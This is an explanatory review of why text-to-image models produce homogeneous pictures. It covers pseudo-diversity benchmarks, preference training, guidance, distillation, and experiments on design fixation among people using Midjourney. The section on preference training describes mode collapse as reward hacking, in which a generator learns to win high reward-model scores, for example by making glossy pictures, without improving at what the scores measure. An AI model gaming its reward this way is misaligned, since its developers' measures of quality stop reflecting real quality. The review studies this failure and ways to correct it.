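FID and recall need real photographs for comparison, and nobody can photograph freedom or loyalty directly. In *ACVA-Bench* (October 2026), Wang, An and colleagues measured variety for such ideas without reference images. They asked six models for a picture expressing each of 150 abstract Chinese words, without suggesting objects or scenes. Each model drew three pictures per word, for a total of 2,700.

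A set of these pictures can look varied and still repeat one idea. Three pictures for "freedom" might be a watercolour, a photograph and a woodcut, all of a bird in flight. An embedding of the whole picture responds to the change of style, so the pictures seem diverse. Wang and colleagues call this pseudo-diversity and look for it in four steps:

1. They calculate the average distance between the embeddings of the three pictures.
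2. An AI model describes the central metaphor of each picture in words.
3. They calculate the average distance between the embeddings of the three descriptions.
4. They compare both distances with the medians for all 900 combinations of model and word. A set is pseudo-diverse if its pictures are further apart than the median but its metaphors are closer together.

The researchers also scored how well each picture expressed its word. They turned dictionary definitions into questions about what the picture shows, and another AI model answered them. For "loyalty", one question was whether one person is giving another lasting support rather than just standing nearby. A picture passed if it scored at least 0.6 out of 1.

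| Model | Pictures that passed | Distance between pictures | Distance between metaphors | Pseudo-diverse sets | Sets low on both distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 90.4% | 0.173 | 0.138 | 6.0% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 79.6% | 0.246 | 0.209 | 20.0% | 32.7% |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 53.6% | 0.228 | 0.194 | 12.0% | 43.3% |
| GLM-Image | 48.7% | 0.274 | 0.262 | 14.7% | 12.7% |
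| Qwen-Image | 12.7% | 0.297 | 0.280 | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| NextStep-1.1 | 10.2% | 0.286 | 0.198 | 31.3% | 24.7% |

OpenAI's GPT Image 2 expressed the words best, but its pictures varied least. For "marriage", it kept drawing wedding rings and hearts and never showed a couple's daily life. Its low rate of pseudo-diversity is not a strength, because most of its pictures were alike on the surface as well. NextStep-1.1 had the most pseudo-diversity. Its pictures differed from one another nearly as much as Qwen-Image's did, but their metaphors were much more alike.

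Overall, 15.8% of the sets were pseudo-diverse. This figure doesn't measure how common the problem is, because the medians used as cutoffs come from the same six models, so half of the sets will always count as visually varied, even if every model is repetitive. The comparison between models is more informative, although it uses only three pictures per word.

Models that expressed the words well tended to vary less, but part of this pattern may come from failed pictures. Qwen-Image had the largest distances between pictures, yet only about one in eight of its pictures passed, and three unrelated failures are also far apart. Wang and colleagues also looked only at the sets in which at least two pictures passed. The share of pseudo-diverse sets hardly changed, at 15.5%, but GPT Image 2 had 136 qualifying sets and NextStep-1.1 had only 15, too few for a fair comparison. Better expression doesn't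 always come with less variety, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Image did better than Qwen-Image-2.0 on both.

Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of variety by average distance, which can hide duplicates. Su and colleagues compared 21 measures of this general type and found that several, including graph entropy, detected changes in diversity better than average distance did. They tested the measures on simulated data and text, so the ranking could differ for pictures.

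A separate test in ACVA-Bench shows how far embeddings can differ from what a picture conveys. It used 30 pairs of related words, such as "oath" and "promise". For Qwen-Image, a program chose the right word for a picture 51.7% of the time using only embeddings, barely above chance, while an AI model that examined the pictures was right 90.6% of the time. For NextStep-1.1, the program did better than the AI model, at 88.3% against 72.8%.

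The AI model's scores agreed only weakly with people's, even on how well pictures expressed their words. Three people rated 90 pictures using the same questions as the model. The rank correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.622, but the correlation between the model's scores and theirs was 0.362. This check did not cover the descriptions of metaphors, on which the measure of pseudo-diversity depends.

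## How training for human preference narrows a model's output

An image model trained only on web pictures produces many images that are dull, badly composed or only loosely related to the prompt. Developers can train it further on human preferences, strengthen the prompt's influence on each image and build a faster version. Each of these steps can improve individual images but make a set of them more alike.

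Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call the loss of variety during preference training *preference mode collapse* in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. A mode here is a kind of picture that a model produces often. They treat the collapse as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without getting better at what the scores are meant to measure.

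### From a taste for gloss to a single style

People can't judge every picture during training, so developers use a reward model, a network that predicts which pictures people prefer. Chen and colleagues used HPS-v2.1, a version of CLIP trained further on human preferences. It computes one embedding of the picture and another of the prompt, and the reward is their cosine similarity.

DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, two leading methods of preference training, use the scores as follows:

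1. The generator draws a group of pictures for one prompt.
2. The reward model scores each picture.
3. A program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the generator so that pictures with a positive result become more likely and those with a negative result less likely.
5. The process repeats with new prompts. Chen and colleagues ran it for 300 steps.

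If four pictures score 0.30, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.36, step 3 gives −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. Scores of 0.310, 0.310, 0.312 and 0.316 would give the same results, because the division removes the size of the differences. Slightly higher scores for one kind of picture can therefore push the model strongly towards it.

The reward model HPS-v2.1 favours smooth, glossy pictures. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the prompt asked for minimalism and the generator returned an oily, over-rendered picture, which a person scored low and the reward model scored high. Adding "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy picture lowered its reward. Without such a correction, each round of training makes gloss more common, whatever the prompt asks for. The reward model also doesn't protect variety, because it scores each picture separately. Ten nearly identical pictures that score 0.36 each have a higher average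 score than ten different ones that score 0.31.

Developers can add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, show why this may not be enough. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

where p_old(x) is the original model's probability of drawing picture x for the prompt, and r(x) is the picture's reward. Suppose a matt picture and a glossy one are equally likely at first and score 0.31 and 0.36. With β = 0.05, the glossy picture becomes 2.7 times as likely as the matt one. With β = 0.01, it becomes 148 times as likely. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single picture with the highest reward.

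Actual training can do worse than this ideal because it calculates the penalty only from pictures the generator currently produces. Once matt pictures stop appearing, nothing pulls the generator back towards them.

### What DivGenBench measures

To measure the collapse, Chen and colleagues built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts with 800 for each of four aspects:

- Identity prompts ask for a portrait with a particular age, ethnicity, gender and facial feature, such as arched eyebrows. The score is the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the faces, so a lower score means more variety.
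- Style prompts name one of 27 art styles, such as Rococo. A program finds the real painting closest in style to each generated picture and estimates how much of a large collection of paintings the model could match. It then divides this by the figure for a separate set of real paintings.
- Layout prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind, such as three boats. The score measures how much the objects' positions differ between pictures.
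- Tone prompts specify saturation, contrast or brightness, for example "dimly lit". The score adds up how much the pictures vary in these three properties.

Of these scores, only the one for layout compares several pictures from the same prompt. The others test whether a model can follow varied instructions, so a model that drew 800 different people for the 800 identity prompts would do well even if rerunning any one prompt always produced the same person. Mistakes can inflate the layout score, since a picture with two boats cannot fully match one with four.

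Training FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using HPS-v2.1 as the reward model, raised its average reward from 0.310 to 0.367, but style coverage fell from 0.179 to 0.044 and the similarity between faces rose from 0.280 to 0.391. Its score on GenEval, a standard test of whether a model draws the right objects in the right numbers and colours, also fell from 0.663 to 0.517. When 20 people chose which of five models best showed the requested variety in tone, they picked the Flow-GRPO model 7.7% of the time and the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7%.

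How far a model collapses depends partly on the reward. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP's score for prompt alignment to the reward, models trained with Flow-GRPO (0.276) and DanceGRPO (0.252) produced faces that were no more alike than the original model's, but they still covered fewer styles.

### Correcting the reward

Adding "realistic" to a prompt works by changing its embedding. Chen and colleagues' remedy, D²-Align, learns a change of this kind instead of relying on hand-picked words. It starts from the prompt's embedding e and a list of numbers b of the same length:

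e₊ = normalise(e + b)

e₋ = normalise(e − b)

ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋)

Corrected reward = cosine similarity of the picture's embedding and ẽ

Normalising scales a list to length 1. The researchers set ω to 1.5, so without normalising, ẽ would be e + 2b. The corrected reward therefore compares each picture with a shifted version of its prompt.

Training has two stages. The first keeps the generator fixed and searches for 3,000 steps for the b that gives the generator's own pictures the highest corrected reward. The second keeps b fixed and trains the generator on the corrected reward for 20 steps. Chen and colleagues describe b as a correction for the reward model's bias. Because the first stage fits b to the original generator's pictures, the method may also work by rewarding pictures that keep the original model's general look.

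| Model | Reward (HPS-v2.1) | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Variety of layout | Variety of tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
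| DanceGRPO with the corrected reward | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

D²-Align beat the original model on every measure in the table, but its comparison with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO is uneven because those two methods trained the generator for 300 steps, while D²-Align trained it for 20. SRPO, an earlier method that also trained for 20 steps, kept most of the variety without D²-Align's correction.

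The last row is a fairer test because Chen and colleagues kept DanceGRPO's settings and replaced only the reward. Variety recovered on all four measures, which is good evidence that the correction itself helps. But the HPS-v2.1 score ended only slightly above the original model's, so some of the recovery may have come from the generator changing less.

Twenty evaluators also compared pictures from the original model and the four training methods for 100 general prompts. They chose D²-Align's as the best overall 48.2% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

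### Rewarding difference

Chen and colleagues blame the collapse on the reward model's biases. Liu and colleagues argue that imperfect rewards are only part of the problem, because training a model to maximise any score for single pictures pushes it towards whichever picture scores highest. If they are right, a model trained on a corrected reward would still converge on one picture, just a different one, though 20 steps of training may be too few for this to appear.

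Their own method, DRIFT, makes three changes to training:

- The generator draws twice as many pictures as it needs for each prompt, and the program trains on a half that lie close together. This leaves out pictures with extreme rewards, which would pull the generator too strongly in one direction.
- The program adds random noise to the prompt's embedding, mostly in the early denoising steps, when the layout forms.
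- Each picture earns a bonus for differing from the others in its group. A cap on the bonus keeps bizarre or broken pictures from earning too much.

Liu and colleagues found that, at the same reward, training on similar pictures led to between 8.6% and 30.8% more variety, depending on the measure, than training on pictures whose rewards differed widely. Adding noise to the prompt's embedding during training also helped, but adding it only when the finished model generated pictures made no noticeable difference.

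The table shows results with PickScore, another reward model, on two versions of Stable Diffusion. GRPO is the training method that DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO adapt.

| Training | Reward, version 1.5 | Vendi Score, version 1.5 | Reward, version 3.5 Medium | Vendi Score, version 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.265 | 79.0 | 0.173 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 36.9 | 0.735 | 36.2 |
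| GRPO with a penalty | 0.550 | 43.7 | 0.741 | 39.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.919 | 44.9 | 0.913 | 44.0 |

DRIFT achieved much higher rewards than GRPO and kept more variety, but its Vendi Scores were about 40% below those of the original models. With a different reward model on version 1.5, a rival method called DiverseGRPO had a higher Vendi Score than DRIFT (48.7 against 45.9).

D²-Align appears to do better, since the model trained with it ended with more variety than the original model. But the two studies used different generators, training lengths and measures, and DivGenBench scores partly reflect how well a model follows instructions, which preference training can improve.

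### Guidance: exaggerating the prompt

A model can also lose variety while it draws, without any further training. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a widely used technique that trades variety for quality. At each denoising step, the network calculates the change to the picture twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The program then exaggerates the difference:

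v_guided = v_empty + w × (v_prompt − v_empty)

The guidance scale w controls how much guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect. If the network predicts a value of 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with the real one, w = 1 leaves the result at 0.5, while w = 7 gives 0.2 + 7 × 0.3 = 2.3.

In an idealised version of guidance, the probability of drawing picture x is proportional to

p(x) × (p(x | prompt) / p(x))^w

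Suppose 60% of a model's pictures of doctors show a white coat and 40% show a suit. Without a prompt, 1% of its pictures show a white coat and 4% show a suit. Prompting for a doctor therefore makes white coats 60 times as common and suits 10 times as common.

| Guidance scale | Weight for white coats | Weight for suits | Doctors in white coats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 60% |
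| 2 | 0.01 × 60² = 36 | 0.04 × 10² = 4 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.01 × 60³ = 2,160 | 0.04 × 10³ = 40 | 98% |

Real guidance follows this formula only roughly, but the example shows how guidance can turn a modest majority into a near-universal default. In a toy example from *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025), guidance removed outliers but bunched the samples at the centre of the data.

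Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, tested what a user loses from this narrowing when they generate many pictures and keep the best. If a model succeeds on a prompt with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k pictures is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For example, one model might succeed 90% of the time on half of all prompts and never on the rest, while another succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt. The first model has the higher average success rate with one picture per prompt (45% against 30%), but the second is ahead with ten (97% against 50%).

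Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large showed a similar pattern when Wang and colleagues generated 256 pictures per prompt. A guidance scale of 7 gave the best results for single pictures, but a scale of 3.5 did better with a few pictures per prompt, and even a scale of 1 beat 7 with enough pictures. Strong guidance made success more reliable on some prompts but left more of the other prompts with no successes at all. On the same test, FLUX.1-dev did best with a scale of 3.5 regardless of the number of pictures, so moderate guidance does not always have this drawback.

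### Distillation: fewer steps, less variety

Distillation trains a fast student model to imitate a slower teacher. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied students that take four denoising steps, while one of the teachers, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, takes 28. Across 100 prompts with ten seeds each, the average distance between pictures of the same prompt was 0.269 for this teacher and 0.214 for its student. The student's pictures varied less but scored higher on HPS-v2.1 (0.309 against 0.290), even though this kind of distillation doesn't use a reward model.

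The training objective helps to explain the loss. In the method Tang and colleagues studied, called distribution matching, the student learns to reduce

D = Σ p_student(x) × ln(p_student(x) / p_teacher(x))

A picture that the student never draws adds nothing to this sum. If the teacher draws two compositions equally often and the student drops one, D is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the student sometimes draws a picture that the teacher never would, D is infinite. Leaving pictures out therefore raises D much less than drawing ones the teacher rarely draws.

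Most of the loss of diversity happens in the first step. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that distilled models seem to fix a picture's structure almost immediately after this step, while their teachers develop it over several steps. When Tang and colleagues had the teacher do the first part of generation and the unchanged student do the rest, the average distance rose from 0.214 to 0.312. They then trained a small correction for the student's first step, which raised the student's average distance to 0.294 without using the teacher during generation, but lowered HPS-v2.1 by 1.5%.

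Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks. Every student did better than its teacher with one picture per prompt, but with up to 256 pictures, the teacher matched the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. One of the students was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which Mucher and colleagues used in their audit against the census. On three prompts that it and its teacher always got right, the teacher's pictures were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as the student's. Audits of quick versions may therefore exaggerate how alike the full models' pictures are.

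Distillation doesn't have to reduce variety. Wang and colleagues trained students of FLUX.1-dev on the same data with three different objectives. The student trained with distribution matching became less varied as training went on, and the one trained to make its pictures indistinguishable from real ones stayed much less varied than the teacher. The third, trained with a method called MeanFlow, learned a shortcut along the teacher's path from noise to picture. Its variety stayed nearly constant, and it scored higher than the teacher when the researchers counted the best of 64 pictures.

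### Do newer models vary less?

These steps are reasons to expect less variety from newer models, but studies of successive models have had conflicting results. Astolfi and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and the distilled model XL-Turbo. They generated ten pictures for each of 5,000 captions of real photographs and measured the average similarity between pictures generated from the same caption. They also calculated recall against real photographs, using one picture for each of 30,000 captions.

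Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the most varied pictures for a single caption, and version 2.1 had the best recall. XL followed the captions most closely. XL-Turbo's pictures most often resembled real photographs, but only slightly more often than version 2.1's, and they were much less varied. The researchers tried many guidance scales and ways of filtering the pictures, so the older models' advantage doesn't depend on one default setting. The drop in skin-tone variety that Wilson and colleagues found between version 1.5 and XL fits the same pattern.

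In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to thirteen open models from 2022 to 2025, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev. They generated 500 pictures for each of 200 categories, trained an image classifier on each model's pictures and tested it on real photographs. When the prompts contained only the category's name, classifiers trained on newer models' pictures did worse.

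Lower accuracy doesn't prove that the pictures were less varied, because unnatural textures also hurt the classifiers. Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore measured coverage, the share of real photographs with at least one generated picture nearby, and found that pictures from many of the poor performers covered only a small part of the real range. Detailed captions raised coverage considerably, especially for models that had done badly with bare names. The newer models seem able to draw varied pictures but seem to depend more on the prompt for variety. The captions described real photographs, so this is a best case that few users could reproduce.

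By contrast, Imagen 3 ranked above the older Imagen 2.5 for diversity in the human evaluation by Albuquerque and colleagues, in which evaluators judged one named attribute at a time. The researchers criticise earlier work, including Astolfi and colleagues' study, for using prompts that neither ask for variation nor control it. The criticism is partly fair, because a caption such as "Two planes flying in the sky over a bridge" specifies much of the picture, and a model that follows it more closely will produce more similar images. But the caption leaves the colours and background open, and these also varied less in the newer models in Astolfi and colleagues' examples.

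The two findings don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and one measures overall similarity while the other counts the values of a single attribute. The evidence that variety has fallen is fairly strong for open models with short prompts but limited for commercial models, which neither Astolfi and colleagues nor Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested.

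## An experiment with designers sketching chatbot avatars

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment, run in May 2023, on whether designers copy an image generator's pictures, ignore them or combine them with other ideas. Sixty people sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar, the character that represents it on screen. Some had no aid, some had Google Images and some had Midjourney.

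### Design fixation

Design fixation means sticking to features of an example or earlier idea when trying to produce new ideas. David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the term in *Design Fixation* (1991) and described it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts". *Studying design fixation with a computer-based task* traces the idea to older psychology experiments, which found that people struggle to see other uses for an object when they know its normal use, and that they can become set in one way of solving a problem.

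Jansson and Smith asked designers to design products such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some designers received only the brief, while others also saw a picture of an existing solution. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those from the group that had seen the picture resembled it more. According to Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design*, this happened even when the designers knew the example's flaws and knew they should avoid them.

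An image generator might weaken fixation by showing designers something they would never have thought of, as some researchers had hoped. But it could instead strengthen fixation by showing them more pictures like the example.

### Twenty minutes and one example

Most participants were students in subjects including design, engineering and business. All had some experience of visual design, but few had worked in the industry. Each of the three groups had ten women and ten men.

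Participants had 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as possible for a chatbot described in the brief as kind, loving, caring and intelligent. The researchers also showed everyone the same example, a cute robot they had drawn. It had 14 features, such as arms and legs, that the researchers planned to look for in the participants' sketches.

All participants drew on paper. The Midjourney group used version 4, which returned four pictures for each prompt. Raters who did not know which group a sketch came from sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types by features such as body, shape and accessories.

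Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used four measures:

- **Design fixation** = features that a sketch shares with the example / 14
- **Fluency** = number of sketches a participant drew
- **Variety** = (types of sketch a participant drew − 1) / (83 − 1)
- **Originality** = 1 − (other participants who drew that type of sketch / 59)

Suppose a participant called Mara draws two robots of the same type, a cat and a cloud with a face:

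| Mara's sketch | Features shared with the example | Fixation | Others who drew this type | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 7 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.80 |
| Second robot | 6 | 0.43 | 12 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 4 | 0.29 | 5 | 0.92 |
| Cloud | 2 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.00 |

Her fluency is 4, her average fixation is 0.34, and her average originality is 0.88. She drew three types, so her variety is 2/82, or 0.02. Variety scores are always this low because nobody can draw 83 types of avatar in 20 minutes.

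Originality is the measure closest to collective diversity, because it depends on what everyone else drew. Mara's cloud would score lower if other participants had also drawn clouds.

### What the groups drew

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues reported their results as coefficients of statistical models, which are hard to interpret. For fixation, the expected number of copied features is 14 × Φ(z), where z is the model's estimate for a group and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. For the group without aid, z was −0.71, which gives 14 × 0.239 = 3.3 features. Image search raised z by 0.27 and Midjourney by 0.32.

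Converting all the estimates gives these approximate figures:

| | No aid | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features shared with the example, out of 14 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Sketches per person | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Types of sketch per person | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Originality | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The figures for sketches per person are each one higher than the published estimates of 4.5, 2.7 and 3.6. Those estimates imply about 217 sketches across the three groups, which is 60 fewer than the actual total, or one per participant. They therefore seem to exclude each person's first sketch. Adding one sketch per person gives the Midjourney group about 92, which matches the number it drew.

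The strongest result is for fixation. If the number of features in a typical sketch made without Midjourney is fixed at 3.3, the statistical model gives an 89% probability that Midjourney added between 0.5 and 2.7 features.

The evidence on fluency and variety is much weaker. For Midjourney, the 89% intervals are 3.3 to 6.8 sketches per person and 2.3 to 4.3 types, and both include the unaided figures. The paper calls the evidence that Midjourney lowered fluency "substantial", but this corresponds to a probability of only 76%. For variety, the probability is 86%.

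The probability that using Midjourney reduced originality is 97%, but the effect is small. A typical unaided sketch was of a type that about eight of the other 59 participants also drew, compared with about ten for a typical sketch by a participant who used Midjourney. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call the effects on originality negligible, but they list lower originality among the main findings in the paper's summary.

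### Was it the AI?

Image search raised fixation nearly as much as Midjourney did. The two tools differed by about a quarter of a feature, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate. The paper concludes that Midjourney caused more fixation than image search, but it doesn't report a direct test of that difference. The data fit equally well with the simpler explanation that looking at pictures of characters leads people to draw more of the usual parts.

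The paper's conclusion also states that Midjourney users had lower fluency and variety than people who used image search. In its own estimates, however, the image-search group drew the fewest sketches and the fewest types.

Fluency fell partly because participants spent time searching or prompting instead of drawing. Comparing the statistical models with and without sketching time suggests that participants with either tool drew for about 15 of the 20 minutes. Midjourney users produced about as many sketches per minute of drawing as unaided participants.

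Midjourney was also slow in 2023, so designers lost some of their time waiting for images. *Behavioral differentiation during the AIGC image generation waiting period* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) found that design students' creativity scores differed with what they did while an image loaded. It suggests that the effect depends partly on whether a designer's attention stays on the task.

Everyone in the avatar experiment saw the robot, so the fixation score cannot show how many of the 3.3 features in unaided sketches were copied. Many characters have eyes, a mouth and arms anyway. Jansson and Smith, by contrast, compared designers who had seen an example with designers who had not. A more detailed sketch may also score higher because it has more parts.

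The experiment therefore supports a conclusion only about novices who have 20 minutes and an example in front of them. Neither tool helped them depart from the example, and both probably made it harder.

### From the brief to the prompt to the sketch

The prompts help to explain why Midjourney didn't lead people away from the robot. The 20 participants in that group wrote 117 prompts, averaging 3.5 words. Of these, 52 contained a word from the brief, such as "kind" or "caring", and 67 contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox". Only 39 prompts had neither. One participant began with "kind loving caring robot".

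In the interviews, participants said they took words from the brief because they felt stuck or wanted to meet its requirements. Trying to meet the requirements is sensible for a finished design but unhelpful for a task that rewards many different ideas. A prompt of three or four words also lets the model determine most of the picture. Midjourney returned 468 pictures, of which 206 (44%) showed humanoid robots similar to the example.

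Many participants then drew what they saw. One said of the pictures, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit". Another, whose only sketch was a robot, started with "chatbot" and added words such as "intelligent" and "kind", which produced similar pictures each time.

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues compared each sketch with the pictures the participant had seen just before drawing it. Sketches tended to share more features with the example when the pictures did too (a rank correlation of 0.56 across 82 sketches). This is consistent with participants copying the pictures but doesn't prove it, because someone who already had a robot in mind could have both prompted Midjourney for a robot and drawn one.

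Other participants moved away from the example but became fixated on Midjourney's images instead, which the researchers call *fixation displacement*. One typed "goddess" and drew three similar sketches of a woman's face. The fixation score doesn't capture this, because a woman's face has little in common with the example robot, so the score may understate how much the tool narrowed people's ideas. Another participant tried prompts such as "dragon", moved on to a robot based on Einstein, dropped that too and ended with an abstract design. The difference seems to be how readily each person abandoned an idea.

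Designers can settle on early pictures even when they have more than 20 minutes and aren't using Midjourney 4. In *GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education*, Xia, Qi and Jin (2026) gave industrial design students 160 minutes to design a wooden toy for older people. Students with Midjourney revised their prompts little and relied heavily on single pictures, whereas those with Pinterest kept refining their search terms. The researchers suspect that polished images encourage students to commit early. Harvard Design Magazine similarly argues that the first picture an AI tool produces now has the same effect as Jansson and Smith's example, and that designers often don't notice they have decided to follow it.

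If words from the brief and polished pictures are the problem, a tool that uses neither might help. Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026), in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, built one called SketchifAI. The user draws a rough outline, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 returns a deliberately sketchy picture based on it. Nine design students designed mascots with three versions of the tool. They had 20 minutes with each version, both to generate pictures and to draw their own ideas on paper:

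| Input to the tool | Ideas drawn by the nine students |
|---|---|
| Typed prompt | 55 |
| Sketch | 68 |
| Sketch with short written tags | 54 |

The probability that sketching increased the number of ideas is only 74%, and the results for variety were inconclusive. Adding tags probably made the ideas slightly less original. The students preferred typing and found sketching alone less enjoyable and less helpful for exploring ideas. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether sketching removes the disadvantage seen in the avatar experiment.

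### Do the models themselves fixate?

The avatar experiment was about fixation in people. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that generative models show it too. They define it as a model exploring only a restricted part of the possible designs, which makes its output repetitive. They suggest that unbalanced training data, the model's architecture and the way people write prompts cause it.

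The researchers asked ten novice designers to create innovative office chairs, using ChatGPT to write descriptions and Midjourney to draw the pictures. The designers submitted 96 chairs, which the researchers compared with 105 office chairs from the Red Dot design competition.

They first compared the keywords in the descriptions. Of the 266 keywords in ChatGPT's descriptions, 180 (68%) did not appear in the Red Dot set, while 312 of the 398 Red Dot keywords (78%) did not appear in ChatGPT's. The researchers interpret the higher figure as a sign of greater diversity, but the two lists share 86 keywords, so the longer list will always have the higher percentage. The Red Dot list was longer at least partly because its descriptions contained more keywords per chair, about 10.5 against 7.4.

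The pictures are better evidence. Chen, Song and colleagues removed the backgrounds and averaged the distance between embeddings across all pairs of chairs in each set. Midjourney's chairs were about 15% closer together than the Red Dot chairs in shape and 17% closer in colour, but only 2% closer in texture and 1% closer for the picture as a whole. All four differences were statistically significant, but the test treated the 4,560 pairs formed from 96 pictures as separate observations. Pairs that share a picture are not independent, so the differences are less certain than they appear.

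Some of the repetition was visible without measurement. Only two of the 96 pictures showed a chair from the front, and most showed it at about 45 degrees. Prompts based on LED lights, feathers and a spider's web produced similar colours. Several designs were ordinary office chairs with a new surface, such as one covered in Mondrian-style blocks. When a designer asked for a chair with a neck brace, Midjourney left out the brace.

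The comparison can't show how much of the difference in variety came from the models. Ten students produced all 96 chairs, using the same two tools and an optional method the researchers had taught them. The researchers chose the Red Dot chairs from competition entries for their variety and quality. Ten students drawing by hand might also have produced a less varied set than those.

It is also unclear whether "fixation" is the right word. Jansson and Smith's designers stuck to an example they had just seen, but a model starting a new picture has no earlier attempt to stick to. Much of what Chen, Song and colleagues describe is homogenised output, which other researchers have measured more directly by running the same prompt many times.

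The researchers also observed that nearly all the participants pasted ChatGPT's text into Midjourney without changing it. Only two edited the prompts themselves. One participant said she paid little attention to the text and looked only at whether the final picture was innovative enough. ChatGPT's tendencies therefore carried over into the pictures. When a designer asked for a chair inspired by a cloud, meaning something soft and cosy, ChatGPT described a sleek, modern office, apparently because it associated the word with cloud computing.

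Seven of the ten designers said that ChatGPT's ideas were similar to one another, and eight said the same of Midjourney's. One of the more experienced designers rejected all of ChatGPT's suggestions as too futuristic and used his own ideas. Experience may therefore protect against fixation, but the study was too small to test this.

### A similar test with a newer tool

Lin and Xie nearly repeated the avatar experiment in *Stimulating or constraining creativity?* (2026). They asked 41 second-year product design students in China to sketch as many chairs as possible without aid, with the image-search service Baidu Images, and with Doubao, an AI assistant that generates text and pictures. Three experts rated the sketches without knowing how the students had produced them.

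The students did better on divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, when they worked unaided or with image search than when they used the AI tool. They still rated the AI tool higher for ease of use, exploration and immersion. Designers' impressions of a tool are therefore poor evidence of whether it helps them.

The result agrees with the avatar experiment on AI but not on image search, which did not show the same disadvantage. But the order of the tasks makes the result less convincing. The students appear to have designed chairs each time, first unaided, then with image search and finally with Doubao, so by the last task they may have been tired or short of new ideas. Also, 25 of the 41 had never used generative AI to come up with designs.

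Although some newer experiments found a disadvantage, experts in the toy study by Xia and colleagues rated the Midjourney group's designs the most original but the least feasible.

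## Design experiments that found gains, and a meta-analysis of 19 studies

Midjourney did not help the designers in the avatar experiment depart from their example. Two other experiments had more favourable results. In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (*Information Systems Research*), Hou, Wang and colleagues concluded that AI reduces fixation while designers look for ideas, but that its effect when they turn an idea into a finished piece depends on their expertise.

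### Posters in two stages

In the first experiment, 192 university students designed a poster to promote a small rural county in south-east China. The 84 who were majoring in design counted as experts, and the other 108, from subjects such as marketing, counted as novices. Everyone received the same photographs, news articles and examples of poster ideas. They spent about 10 minutes on ideas and rough designs, then about 27 minutes developing a final design. The researchers randomly gave them Stable Diffusion for the first stage, the second, both or neither.

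The second experiment repeated this procedure with 120 working designers, who made an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income area as part of a real competition. They used Midjourney 6.1, a much newer model. In both experiments, three design professionals rated the work from each stage for novelty, relevance and complexity on a scale from 1 to 7.

The table shows how much each group's average novelty exceeded that of the group without AI. The figures for final designs come from adding the published effects for the two stages.

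| When AI was available | Students, first stage | Students, final design | Professionals, first stage | Professionals, final design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas only | +1.32 | +1.00 | +2.71 | +1.63 |
| Execution only | +0.03 | +0.50 | +0.28 | +0.88 |
| Both stages | +0.83 | +0.76 | +2.64 | +1.59 |

AI clearly raised the ratings of early designs, by about the same amount for expert and novice students. Hou and colleagues put the students' gain at 76% for novelty, 24% for relevance and 97% for complexity. These percentages make the change sound larger than it was, because the scores were low. All the students' early designs averaged only 1.74 for novelty on a scale that starts at 1, and none scored above 4.33.

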